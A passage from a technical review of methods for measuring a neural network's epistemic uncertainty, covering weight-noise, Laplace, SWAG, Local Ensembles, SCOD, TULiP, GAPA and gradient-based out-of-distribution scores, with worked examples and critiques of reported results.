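PEP improves calibration, which is averaged over many images, but a measure of ignorance has to identify the particular images that the network knows little about. A perfectly calibrated network can still fail completely at this. With PEP, DenseNet169 classified 76.26 per cent of the test images correctly. If it had stated 76.26 per cent confidence in every prediction, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would have predicted its mistakes no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

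PEP also uses only the mean of the copies' predictions. The spread of those predictions for a single image would serve as an uncertainty score, but Mehrtash and colleagues did not test whether it was larger for images that the network got wrong.

They ran one test with unfamiliar images, in which they trained a large network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then showed it test images from all ten. They measured how well the familiar and unfamiliar images separated with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when two distributions overlap less. PEP raised the divergence from the original network's 0.47 to 0.72, but temperature scaling achieved nearly all of that improvement without perturbing the weights, reaching 0.71. In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) found that random noise on the weights of an ImageNet network was slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images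 than the plain probability of the top class. The AUROC was 0.725 against 0.735 for images close to the training data and 0.844 against 0.860 for more distant ones.

### Detecting generated images

A more recent experiment tests the movement of the output directly. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to tell AI-generated images from photographs without training a detector on examples of either. They used DINOv2, a large vision network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Because DINOv2 was trained on photographs, they expected it to be more uncertain about generated images, and they expected weight noise to reveal the difference.

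They add Gaussian noise to the weights once and run each test image through both the original and the noisy network. If f is the list of features, scaled to length 1, the score is

‖f(x; w + δ) − f(x; w)‖² = 2 − 2 · (cosine similarity of the two lists)

The method labels an image as generated if its score is high, which means that the features moved a lot. Nie and colleagues derive the score as an upper bound on the variance of DINOv2's training output. They cannot compute that variance directly because it depends on a second network that they do not have.

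The noise varies somewhat across the network. Nie and colleagues perturb only the first 19 of DINOv2's 24 blocks of layers, because noise in the last few disrupts the features of photographs too much. They also set the variance of the noise in each block in proportion to the mean value of its weights. They usually choose which blocks to perturb using a small set of photographs and generated images, but photographs alone worked about as well.

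On a benchmark of ImageNet photographs and images from nine generators, weight noise had an average AUROC of 0.880. It ranged from 0.771 for DiT, a diffusion model, to 0.942 for BigGAN, an older kind of generator. RIGID, a similar method that adds noise to the image instead of the weights, averaged 0.836. Monte Carlo dropout on DINOv2 reached 0.816, but the network was not trained with dropout. The confidence of ordinary ImageNet classifiers was much less useful, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.66.

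The method was less accurate on images from some other generators. On DRCT-2M, which consists mostly of images from versions of Stable Diffusion, it classified 70.9 per cent of images correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between photographs and generated images may narrow as generators improve.

Another version fine-tunes DINOv2 to be more sensitive to weight noise on generated images and less sensitive on photographs. Its average AUROC on the ImageNet benchmark was 0.956. But because this training directly increases sensitivity on generated images, high sensitivity is no longer evidence that the network has learned little about them.

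### Is the sensitivity really ignorance?

The best evidence that the untrained score tracks unfamiliarity comes from images of bedrooms made by seven generators. Nie and colleagues used a standard distance called FID to measure how far the features of each generator's images lay from those of real photographs. The AUROC rose in the same order as the FID, from 0.739 for the closest generator to 0.953 for the furthest. There would be no reason to expect this order if the score reflected only an artefact unrelated to this distance.

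The method's mistakes also support the interpretation that it detects unfamiliar images rather than generated ones specifically. It misclassified cartoons drawn by people as generated because their features moved roughly as much as those of generated images.

However, the result depends heavily on the network. On the ImageNet benchmark, the AUROC was 0.728 for the smallest version of DINOv2, 0.880 for the version in the main experiments and 0.849 for the largest. It was only 0.683 for BLIP, which is trained on images with text. Nie and colleagues suggest that such networks mainly capture the meaning of an image and miss subtle visual differences. If so, low sensitivity may only mean that the network's features leave out whatever makes the image unusual.

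These tests all measure how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs. They do not show whether it would predict errors, because DINOv2's outputs here cannot be right or wrong. Generated images may also differ from photographs in fine texture, which could affect sensitivity for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. A stricter test would use only photographs and compare subjects that were common in the training data with rare ones.

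Nie and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by the number of training examples. This supports using noise with that covariance, but the noise they add has a different shape and does not shrink as the number of photographs grows.

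They then offer a proof that average sensitivity is at least as high for generated images as for photographs. They assume that training ends at a flat minimum, where average sensitivity on the training photographs is close to zero, and use a standard bound to extend this to new photographs. Sensitivity is the squared length of a gradient, so it cannot be negative, and the result follows.

This proves very little, because the same inequality would hold for any set of images, including other photographs. If the sensitivity for photographs is clearly above zero, the argument cannot show which kind of image has the higher sensitivity. It does seem to be above zero in DINOv2, where noise in the nineteenth block alone lowered the similarity between the original and noisy features of photographs to 0.715. Nie and colleagues add that generated images lie where the loss has higher curvature because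 training did not cover them, but this assumes what the proof was supposed to show. That assumption would be false in the two-weight regression. If all the training points were at (10, 0), the sensitivity there would be a hundred times as high as at (0, 1), where the data would not constrain the prediction.

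## Noise shaped by the training data: Laplace approximations and their relatives

Noise shaped by the curvature of the training loss gave the right variances in the small models, but the curvature matrix of a network with millions of weights is far too large to invert. Laplace approximations and related methods differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns a trained network into a Gaussian posterior in three steps:

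1. Train the network with a penalty on large weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The result w* is a maximum of the posterior.
2. Compute H, the second derivatives of the summed training loss at w*, and add P, the precision of the prior.
3. Invert the sum to get Σ.

The justification is a second-order Taylor expansion around w*:

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ (H + P) (w − w*)

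The first-order term is zero because w* is a maximum. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior has mean w* and covariance

Σ = (H + P)⁻¹

In the two-weight regression, this is the exact posterior covariance.

People often replace the Hessian H with the Fisher information. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) points out that training often stops before the network converges. H may then have negative eigenvalues, and inverting it could produce negative variances. The Fisher information has no negative eigenvalues and requires only first derivatives.

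The cheapest form of Σ keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which ignores all correlations between weights. This can hide exactly what the data leave open. Suppose that all 100 training points in the regression lie at (1, 1). They determine the sum of the two weights but provide no information about the difference. With a prior precision of 1, the variances are:

at (1, 1): exact 2/201 ≈ 0.01, diagonal 2/101 ≈ 0.02

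at (1, −1): exact 2, diagonal 2/101 ≈ 0.02

The diagonal form gives the familiar input and the unfamiliar one the same variance, although the second should be about 200 times as large.

The Kronecker-factored form, which Ritter, Botev and Barber applied to the Laplace approximation in 2018, keeps the correlations within each layer. If a is the list of inputs to a layer and g is the gradient with respect to its outputs, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ. The exact Fisher information averages products of these gradients over the training data. The Kronecker-factored form averages the two parts separately:

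F ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the whole of one matrix by each entry of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact matrix has a trillion entries, and the two factors have a million each. This form handles the (1, −1) example correctly, because aaᵀ records that the two inputs always move together, but it leaves out correlations between layers.

A third option is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The variance is then φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features fed into that layer. Σ may be small enough to compute in full, but two inputs with the same features get the same variance, as with the dog and the cat earlier. For language models, people often apply the Laplace approximation only to the small low-rank matrices added during fine-tuning.

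Given Σ, one could sample weights and run the network with each sample, but the curved valleys in the loss make this unreliable, as the digit classifier with 15 per cent accuracy showed. The linearised prediction avoids the problem by replacing the network with f(x; w*) + J(w − w*). Its output is exactly Gaussian, with mean f(x; w*) and variance JΣJᵀ. For a classifier with two classes, an output m and a variance v, a standard approximation to the average probability is

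p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

where the sigmoid function converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. A larger variance reduces the network's confidence without changing the predicted class, because the sign of m stays the same.

### Confidence far from the training data

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used this formula to show what uncertainty in the last layer alone can achieve. The output of a rectifier network grows roughly in proportion to distance as an input moves far away in most directions, so an ordinary network's confidence approaches 1 where it has no data at all. With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, the standard deviation of the output also grows in proportion to distance. The ratio of the two levels off, and the confidence has a limit of at most

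sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

where μ is the list of trained last-layer weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

For example, take a single feature with a trained weight of 2 and a posterior variance of 1. When the feature reaches 10, the ordinary network's confidence is within about two billionths of 1, but with the Laplace approximation it can never exceed 0.96. If more data reduce the posterior variance to 0.01, this limit rises so close to 1 that it has little practical effect. The theorem therefore rules out complete certainty far from the data, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence there.

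### SWAG

SWAG takes Σ from the path of training and needs no second derivatives. Maddox, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019). They continue training an already trained network with a constant learning rate and save copies of the weights along the way. The average of the copies is the centre of the Gaussian, and the covariance is

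Σ = ½ [ V + DDᵀ / (K − 1) ]

V is a diagonal matrix with the variance of each weight across the copies. D has K columns, which record how far each of the last K copies was from the average, and it captures some of the correlations that V ignores. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights from the Gaussian and averages the networks' outputs. Schmitt and colleagues suggest putting SWAG's Σ into the formula JΣJᵀ, which would take less compute, but they leave this to future work.

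SWAG should work well if training wanders further along the directions that the data leave open. However, this isn't true even in linear regression. Let h be the average curvature along some direction, η the learning rate and B the number of examples in each training batch. If the label noise has variance 1, the gradient noise along that direction has variance h/B. For small η, the weights settle into a spread of

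variance ≈ η · (h/B) / (2h) = η / (2B)

More data along a direction strengthens the pull towards the minimum, but it makes the gradients noisier by the same factor, so h cancels and SWAG reduces to equal noise in every direction. SWAG is even worse at detecting ignorance when the data provide no information about a weight. If a weight's input is zero in every training example, the weight gets no gradient from the data, so it doesn't fluctuate and its variance is zero. Deep networks don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the example shows that the spread of the weights during training doesn't necessarily match the shape of the posterior.

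### Local Ensembles

A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't need a full posterior. In Local Ensembles, the score depends only on how much of an input's gradient lies along directions that have little effect on the training loss. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, find the m eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues and put them in the columns of a matrix U. The score is the length of the part of the gradient that these eigenvectors do not cover:

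score(x) = ‖ (I − UUᵀ) Jᵀ ‖

To first order, noise of equal strength in the remaining directions would give the output a standard deviation proportional to this score. The method therefore amounts to removing the directions that the data determine and perturbing the rest equally. Madras and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian because it breaks down when an eigenvalue is near zero, which is where the data do not determine the prediction.

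In the original two-weight regression, with m = 1, the score is the absolute value of x₂. This correctly ranks (0, 1) above (1, 0). But (10, 0) gets a score of zero, although its Bayesian variance of 0.99 is larger than the 0.5 at (0, 1). The score also doesn't fall as data are added, unless the user responds to the added curvature by choosing a larger m.

Rescaling can also reverse the ranking. The four-weight network has 100 training points at x = 1 and one at x = −1. When all the weights are 1, the largest eigenvalue is 200 and belongs to the direction that controls the output at x = 1. If w₂ is 20 and v₂ is 0.05, the network computes the same function, but the single point at x = −1 now produces an eigenvalue of about 400. With m = 1, the method then removes the direction that controls the output at x = −1 instead, so the score there drops to zero, while the score at x = 1 is about 1.4.

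Madras and colleagues compared the score with real ensembles on four small tabular datasets. They trained 20 networks on each dataset and compared the score for each test input, averaged over the networks, with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The correlation was 0.87 on wine quality, 0.76 on both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 on diabetes. These results are good evidence that the score tracks disagreement between independently trained networks, but the correlation may be weaker for a single network's score.

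They also tested a situation much like the (1, −1) example by adding features to the training data that were combinations of existing features, then breaking the relationship in some of the test data. The score detected the broken relationships better than the distance to the nearest familiar example, whether they measured distance between the inputs or between the network's internal activations.

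The results on photographs of faces were weaker. The training set contained only photographs in which two attributes agreed. For example, every man wore glasses and no woman did. The networks misclassified between 90 and 98 per cent of the test photographs in which the attributes disagreed. To detect these, Madras and colleagues computed a score from the gradient of the loss for each possible label and took the lowest. When the label was sex, the AUROC was 0.770 with glasses as the other attribute and 0.684 with hats. One minus the probability of the top class did almost as well, at 0.738 and 0.677. When the label was attractiveness, both methods had AUROCs below 0.5. When the gradient of the prediction replaced the gradient of the loss, the AUROC ranged from 0.364 to 0.582 across the four tests.

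The choice of m also matters. If m is too low, the score includes directions that the data determine well, and if m is too high, it misses some that the data leave open. In their toy problem, a noisy sine curve with a gap in the training data, two eigenvectors were enough for an AUROC above 0.9, and ten worked best. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) applies the score to a similar sine problem, using both small neural networks and quantum circuits, and finds that the score's success still depends heavily on m.

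### SCOD

SCOD, short for Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection, replaces the sharp cut-off at m with a gradual discount. For a network with one output and a squared-error loss, the score of Sharma and colleagues is

score(x) = ε² [ ‖J‖² − Σⱼ (λⱼ / (λⱼ + c)) (J · uⱼ)² ]

Here λⱼ and uⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the average Fisher information over the training data, and ε² is the variance of the prior. The constant c is 1/(2Mε²), where M is the number of training examples. The method starts with the squared length of the gradient and subtracts the part that lies along familiar directions. It subtracts nearly all of the part along uⱼ when λⱼ is much larger than c, and almost none when λⱼ is much smaller. Since c shrinks as M grows, more training data lowers the score.

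The sum would have too many terms for a large network, so SCOD keeps only the k largest eigenvalues. Leaving out the others can only raise the score, which Sharma and colleagues consider the safer error. To find the eigenvectors, they use matrix sketching, which multiplies a large matrix by random matrices to produce a much smaller one that preserves its main directions. This takes a single pass through the training data, without storing the full Fisher information. Scoring a new input then requires gradients at that input but no weight sampling.

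SCOD was tested on three regression and three classification tasks. In one, the network was trained on data about red wines and tested on white wines. In another, it was trained on images taken on clear mornings by a camera on an aircraft's wing, and tested on images from other times of day and other weather. SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five networks. The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation also matched the ensemble in many settings, but it needed repeated runs with sampled weights and was very sensitive to its regularisation settings. Local Ensembles did worse than SCOD on many tasks, especially with the 50,000 aircraft images.

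On CIFAR-10, SCOD did better when it used only the last 15 per cent of the network's layers. With all the layers, its AUROC was above 0.9 but still lower than that of the entropy of the network's own predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Sharma and colleagues suspect that early layers compute features that suit almost any natural image, so their gradients are of little use for telling whether an image is unfamiliar.

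### Delta Variances and a weather simulator

The formula JΣJᵀ also works for quantities that one calculates from a network's outputs. Schmitt and colleagues call the resulting estimates Delta Variances. If u is the quantity of interest, its gradient with respect to the weights replaces J, and Σ stays the same:

Var(u) ≈ ∇u Σ ∇uᵀ

Their example estimates ten-year survival and its uncertainty without ten years of data or another trained model. Suppose 90 of 100 patients survive a year. The estimated yearly rate θ is 0.9, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, so its standard deviation is 0.03. If the rate stays constant, the chance of surviving ten years is θ¹⁰, or about 0.35. Multiplying the standard deviation of θ by the derivative 10θ⁹, which is about 3.87, gives a standard deviation of about 0.12 for the ten-year estimate.

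The main experiment used GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and feeds its predictions back in to forecast further. Schmitt and colleagues retrained a smaller version on weather from 1979 to 2013. They estimated the uncertainty of forecasts up to five days ahead for quantities such as rainfall, the cube of wind speed (which determines the power of a wind turbine) and the highest temperature in an area. Across two network architectures, they tested 252 quantities, each on about 6,000 cases from 2018 to 2021. They checked whether forecasts with higher variance tended to have larger errors, how quickly the average error fell as they removed the most uncertain cases, and how likely the observed weather was given the variances.

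Σ was the inverse of a diagonal Fisher information. The baselines were an ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs. The ensemble had the best results on average. Delta Variances came close with much less computation, since a Delta Variance takes almost no additional training and only one gradient computation. Adjusting Σ with a separate factor for each block of weights, fitted to validation data, improved the results further.

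The experiment shows that the formula can be useful with a very crude Σ, but it doesn't isolate the training data's contribution to Σ, because it includes no comparison with equal noise on every weight. Schmitt and colleagues also tuned the regularisation of Σ separately for each quantity, over a range from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁹. Strong enough regularisation outweighs the Fisher information and makes Σ nearly equal for every weight.

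### TULiP

*TULiP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference that would remain if a network's outputs were perturbed before training ended and training then continued. The further training would remove nearly all of the difference at training inputs, but much of it could remain at unfamiliar inputs, because no data would correct it there.

Nobody has to carry out the extra training, because the difference has an upper bound. If f is the original network after training and f̂ is the perturbed one,

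‖f(z) − f̂(z)‖ ≤ min over training inputs x of C‖J(z) − J(x)‖ + 2α + β

Here α limits the size of the perturbation, β is the largest difference that remains on the training data, and C is a constant. The bound is low when some training input has almost the same gradient as z. The proof assumes that gradients hardly change during training, which is true of extremely wide networks but not of ordinary ones.

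A looser bound avoids the need for the training data. Zhang and colleagues estimate it as

S(z) = s² [ A(z) + Ā − λD(z) ]

A(z) is the average squared movement of the output when equal noise is added to the weights, and Ā is the average of A over familiar validation images. D(z) measures how far the output moves when the weights shift along the line from their average starting values to their trained values. The constants s and λ set the scale and the importance of D. D carries information about the training data because the trained weights come from adding up gradient steps on that data. If the gradient at z resembles the gradients from training, moving the weights along this line changes the output a lot, and S is low.

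TULiP then rescales the noisy copies' outputs so that their total variance equals S, averages their probabilities and takes the entropy of the average as its score. With ten noisy copies, this score detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the original network's entropy did. For a network trained on ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.766 to 0.784 on unfamiliar images close to the training data and from 0.862 to 0.889 on more distant ones. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.881 to 0.894 on close images and from 0.908 to 0.923 on distant ones. On close images, TULiP ranked first for three of the four training sets but fourth for CIFAR-100. On distant images, ASH, which simplifies a network's activations instead of perturbing its weights, reached 0.957 for ImageNet, well above TULiP's 0.889.

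The most useful result for judging weight noise comes from S alone, without the entropy. With λ set to zero, S includes only the response to equal noise. Including D improved the AUROC on distant images by more than 15 per cent in the ImageNet test, so even indirect information about the training data helped considerably.

### Moving the uncertainty from weights to activations

GAPA (Gaussian Process Activations) keeps the weights fixed and treats the activations as uncertain. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, run the training data through the network and store the inputs to the activation functions of selected layers. They then replace each of these functions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its mean is the original function, so the network's prediction stays the same. Its variance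 is close to zero near the stored values and grows with distance from them. A single run of the network carries the variance to the output.

Bergna and colleagues compared GAPA with several forms of the Laplace approximation on unfamiliar images. Networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) received pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and vice versa. ResNet-44 and ResNet-56, both trained on CIFAR-10, received photographs of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC.

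| Method | Trained on digits | Trained on clothing | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.923 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.855 | 0.917 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.924 | 0.850 | 0.895 | 0.934 |
| GAPA | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.953 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.923 | 0.850 | – | – |
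| Deep ensemble | 0.936 | 0.863 | – | – |

The Kronecker-factored form was much better than the diagonal one on the two small networks, which fits the argument about correlations, but on the larger networks both were worse than the original network's own confidence. GAPA did well in all four tests, though it was not the best on every measure. The Kronecker-factored form had a lower negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 (0.193 against GAPA's 0.230 with ResNet-56). VaLLA, a more elaborate version of the linearised Laplace approximation, detected the house numbers slightly better with ResNet-56, at 0.960, but took 364 seconds to process the test data, compared with 3.3 seconds for GAPA.

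They also applied GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, to distinguish Wikipedia text from other web text. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance because its estimate of the Fisher information was close to zero. GAPA did better than any single rescaling of the model's outputs could. But Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that the web text was probably familiar to LLaMA and unfamiliar only relative to the stored activations from Wikipedia text. The result therefore shows that GAPA can detect text that differs from the stored examples, but this difference doesn't necessarily indicate a gap in what the model has learned.

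### An accurate posterior can still predict badly

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more accurate posterior can produce worse predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation but can come much closer to the true posterior than a single Gaussian, and averaged the networks' predictions. On corrupted images, these averages could be less accurate than a single network with ordinary training.

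The cause is easiest to see in handwritten digits, where some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it have no effect on the training outputs, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero. If noise brightens the pixel in a test image, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but each network drawn from the posterior multiplies the pixel's value by a random weight. Averaging would cancel these random contributions in a linear model, but it generally doesn't in a deep network, so the averaged prediction gets worse.

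The same thing happens whenever the training inputs have an exact linear relationship. If c · x is zero for every training input x, adding any multiple of c to a first-layer unit's weights leaves all the training outputs unchanged. The data therefore provide no information along c, and with a Gaussian prior of equal variance in every direction, the posterior along c equals the prior. Several cruder methods avoid the problem. In a deep ensemble with a weight penalty, the penalty shrinks each network's weights along c towards zero, and SWAG gives that direction no spread because the data produce no gradient along it.

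Izmailov and colleagues propose changing the prior on the first layer's weights. If S is the covariance of the training inputs, the new prior has covariance

αS + εI

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior variance is then small along any direction in which the training inputs hardly vary, so the sampled networks mostly ignore changes along it. For convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches, S is the covariance of the patches.

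This helps prediction but can make the variance useless as a warning. Suppose all 100 training points in the two-weight regression lie at (1, 0). With the usual prior, the variance is about 0.01 there and 1 at the unfamiliar point (0, 1). With the new prior and an ε of 0.0001, the variance at (0, 1) is only 0.0001, about a hundred times lower than at (1, 0). The new prior improves the prediction if the second input is irrelevant, but if that input matters, the prediction will be wrong and the low variance will make it look safe. We can't tell which is true from the training data, because the second input was zero in every example.

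## Gradient size as a shortcut, and the dispute over its sign

When every weight gets small noise of equal strength, the output variance is σ²‖J‖², so one can use the length of the gradient J as the score instead of adding noise. This shortcut requires no sampling, choice of σ or training data. Unlike a Laplace approximation, it does not weight the gradient by the curvature of the training loss, which would require that data.

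A classifier assigns a probability to every class, so one could measure several gradients. Researchers have chosen different ones, and they disagree about whether a large gradient means that an input is unfamiliar or familiar.

### The case for reading large gradients as ignorance

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, argue that a large gradient indicates ignorance. They want a score that works for any trained classifier, even without access to its training data.

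They first claim that equal noise on the weights approximates the posterior when training data are unlimited. Their proof uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, as the argument about generated images did. The posterior's covariance shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and the noise's covariance σ²I also shrinks to zero if σ does. From this they conclude that the two distributions become the same.

This doesn't follow, because two covariances can both shrink to zero and still have different shapes. In the two-weight regression with a flat prior, the posterior variance of w₂ stays 100 times that of w₁, however many points are added in the same proportions. Wang and Ji also give an upper bound on the distance between the two distributions, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For the regression, one term of the bound is at least 0.9 for every σ and every amount of data. Another term grows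 with the squared number of weights, divided by the number of training examples, so a network with a million weights would need far more than a trillion examples to make that term small. Wang and Ji accept that their assumptions are hard to meet, but argue that the assumptions needn't hold strictly, since most datasets are large and training usually adds altered copies of the examples.

Their next claim is that the gradient is zero at familiar inputs. At a trained optimum, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the training set, but the gradients at individual inputs can be large and cancel one another. The proof rules out such cancellation by assuming unlimited training examples in a small neighbourhood of one input, all with the same label, and weights that are optimal for that neighbourhood alone. In a real network, the same weights have to fit every input.

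The gradient of the output can be nonzero even where the gradient of the loss vanishes. With a squared-error loss, the gradient of the loss at a training point is the prediction error times J, the gradient of the output. In linear regression, training can reduce the error to zero without changing J.

The third claim concerns a score called ExGrad, which Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, had introduced. It is the average length of the gradient of the log probability, with each class c weighted by its predicted probability:

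ExGrad(x) = Σ_c p_c ‖∇ log p_c‖

Wang and Ji prove that a multiple of this score is an upper bound on how much small weight noise changes the predicted probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is correct but loose. To first order the divergence doesn't change at all, because

Σ_c p_c ∇ log p_c = ∇ Σ_c p_c = ∇1 = 0

The leading term is second-order, and for equal noise it is (σ²/2) Σ_c p_c ‖∇ log p_c‖². Weight noise therefore measures the average squared gradient, which is closely related to ExGrad. But neither quantity has to be small where data are plentiful.

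### What the gradient measures in a logistic model

A logistic model with two classes shows what these scores respond to. The probability of one class is p = sigmoid(w · x), and its gradient is

dp/dw = p(1 − p)x

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.0099 when p is 0.99 and 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. If all inputs have the same length, ranking them by gradient size is the same as ranking them by the model's own confidence. A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.9999 gets a score 2,500 times smaller than one given with a probability of 0.5, so the score misses the same confident errors that the model's confidence misses.

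The formula doesn't include the amount of training data, as with equal noise in the two-weight regression, so aleatoric uncertainty can keep the score high even with unlimited data. If 70 per cent of the labels at some input belong to one class, the right value of p is 0.7, and p(1 − p) stays at 0.21 however many examples one collects.

This objection applies to probabilities. The gradient of the raw output w · x is x, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A network that predicts numbers instead of class probabilities also has no factor of p(1 − p).

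### GradNorm and the opposite sign

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, read large gradients as a sign that an input is familiar. Their score, GradNorm, uses a different gradient:

GradNorm(x) = ‖ ∂KL(u ‖ p) / ∂W ‖₁

Here u gives every class the same probability, p is the network's prediction, W contains the last layer's weights, and the norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries. Treating each class in turn as the correct label and averaging the loss gradients gives the same gradient. Its size measures how strongly a training step would push the prediction towards u. A confident prediction is far from u, so its gradient tends to be large.

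In the logistic model, averaging over the two labels gives a gradient of (p − ½)x. ExGrad comes to 2p(1 − p)‖x‖. For an input of length 1, the two scores are:

| p | ExGrad | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.49 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 |

Since 2p(1 − p) equals ½ − 2(p − ½)², ExGrad and GradNorm rank inputs of equal length in exactly opposite orders. Treating a large ExGrad as a sign of unfamiliarity therefore flags the same inputs, and gets the same AUROC, as treating a large GradNorm as a sign of familiarity. Both methods rely on the model being more confident on familiar inputs, so both misjudge an unfamiliar input that gets a confident prediction.

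Huang and colleagues saw the sign change within a single network. When they replaced the uniform target with the network's predicted class, familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones. They expected this, since training reduces the loss on familiar images. The gradient sizes of the two groups also overlapped much more, so detection was worse.

In the main test of GradNorm, a network trained on ImageNet was shown unfamiliar images from four other collections, covering plants and animals, scenes, and textures. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.827 for energy, a score computed from the network's raw outputs, and 0.793 for the probability of the top class. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images, GradNorm also accepted 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 71.0 per cent for energy.

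GradNorm did better than confidence alone because it also includes the size of the features. If h is the list of features fed into the last layer and C is the number of classes, the two scores for that layer are

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_c |p_c − 1/C|

ExGrad = 2‖h‖₁ · Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c)

Huang and colleagues found that familiar ImageNet images had larger features and more confident predictions. Feature size alone had an AUROC of 0.747 and the confidence factor 0.817, so multiplying them helped. In ExGrad the two factors conflict, because unfamiliar images have less confident predictions but smaller features. Igoe and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.694 for ExGrad on the same benchmark. The conflict is probably not the whole reason, since a reversed version of the confidence factor also got worse when they multiplied it by feature size. They suspect that the benchmark's 1,000 classes also contribute.

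### Whether gradients add anything

These formulas contain only the features and the predicted probabilities, which the network computes anyway. Igoe and colleagues therefore asked whether the gradients were necessary. They took existing classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and tested each on images from the other two collections. Averaged over the six pairs, the best version of ExGrad had an AUROC of 0.926 and the best version of GradNorm 0.906. Without the feature size, the second factors reached 0.933 for ExGrad and 0.935 for GradNorm.

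In Igoe and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, where feature size did matter, GradNorm scored 0.864. Multiplying ‖h‖₁ by energy scored 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four collections of unfamiliar images. Using a different measure of feature size raised the score to 0.917, but they admit the comparison isn't fair because they picked that measure using the test images.

One of the scores tested was the length of the probability-weighted average gradient, Σ_c p_c ∇ log p_c. As shown above, this is exactly zero for every input, yet its computed value had an AUROC of up to 0.741. This is probably due to rounding error, which tends to be larger when the gradients being added are larger. An AUROC well above chance therefore doesn't establish that a score measures what its formula describes.

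Igoe and colleagues also tested the usual explanation for gradient scores, that an unfamiliar image has a large gradient because the network would have to learn new features to represent it. If so, the early and middle layers should provide useful information, since most of the features form there. They built a score that adds the gradients from one training example of each class to that of the test image, so that any change to the weights would have to suit familiar images too. Its AUROC fell from 0.925 with the last layer alone to 0.787 with all the layers, although the results varied widely between pairs of datasets. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern for GradNorm, with 0.863 for the last layer and 0.811 for all the weights.

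Huang and colleagues defend gradients by pointing out that GradNorm detects unfamiliar images much better than the divergence KL(u ‖ p) from which they derive it. This is a fair argument against using the divergence alone, but the divergence leaves out feature size, and one can multiply by that without computing a gradient.

### Wang and Ji's reply

Wang and Ji accept that earlier gradient scores often did no better than simple measures of confidence, which they regard as mainly aleatoric. Their answer is to improve the gradient score in three ways:

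- They weight each class by the square root of its probability and use squared gradients: Σ_c √p_c ‖∇ log p_c‖². They call this REGrad.
- They multiply the contribution of layer l by exp(λl), with λ between 0.2 and 0.4, so that later layers count for more.
- They add slight noise to the input, not the weights, and average the gradients over 100 noisy copies and the original.

The square root makes REGrad's score fall more slowly than ExGrad's as confidence rises. In the logistic model, REGrad's score is about 35 times higher at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.9999, while ExGrad's is 2,500 times higher. But REGrad still falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5, so it ranks inputs of equal length in the same order as ExGrad. Any improvement has to come from feature size, earlier layers or having more than two classes.

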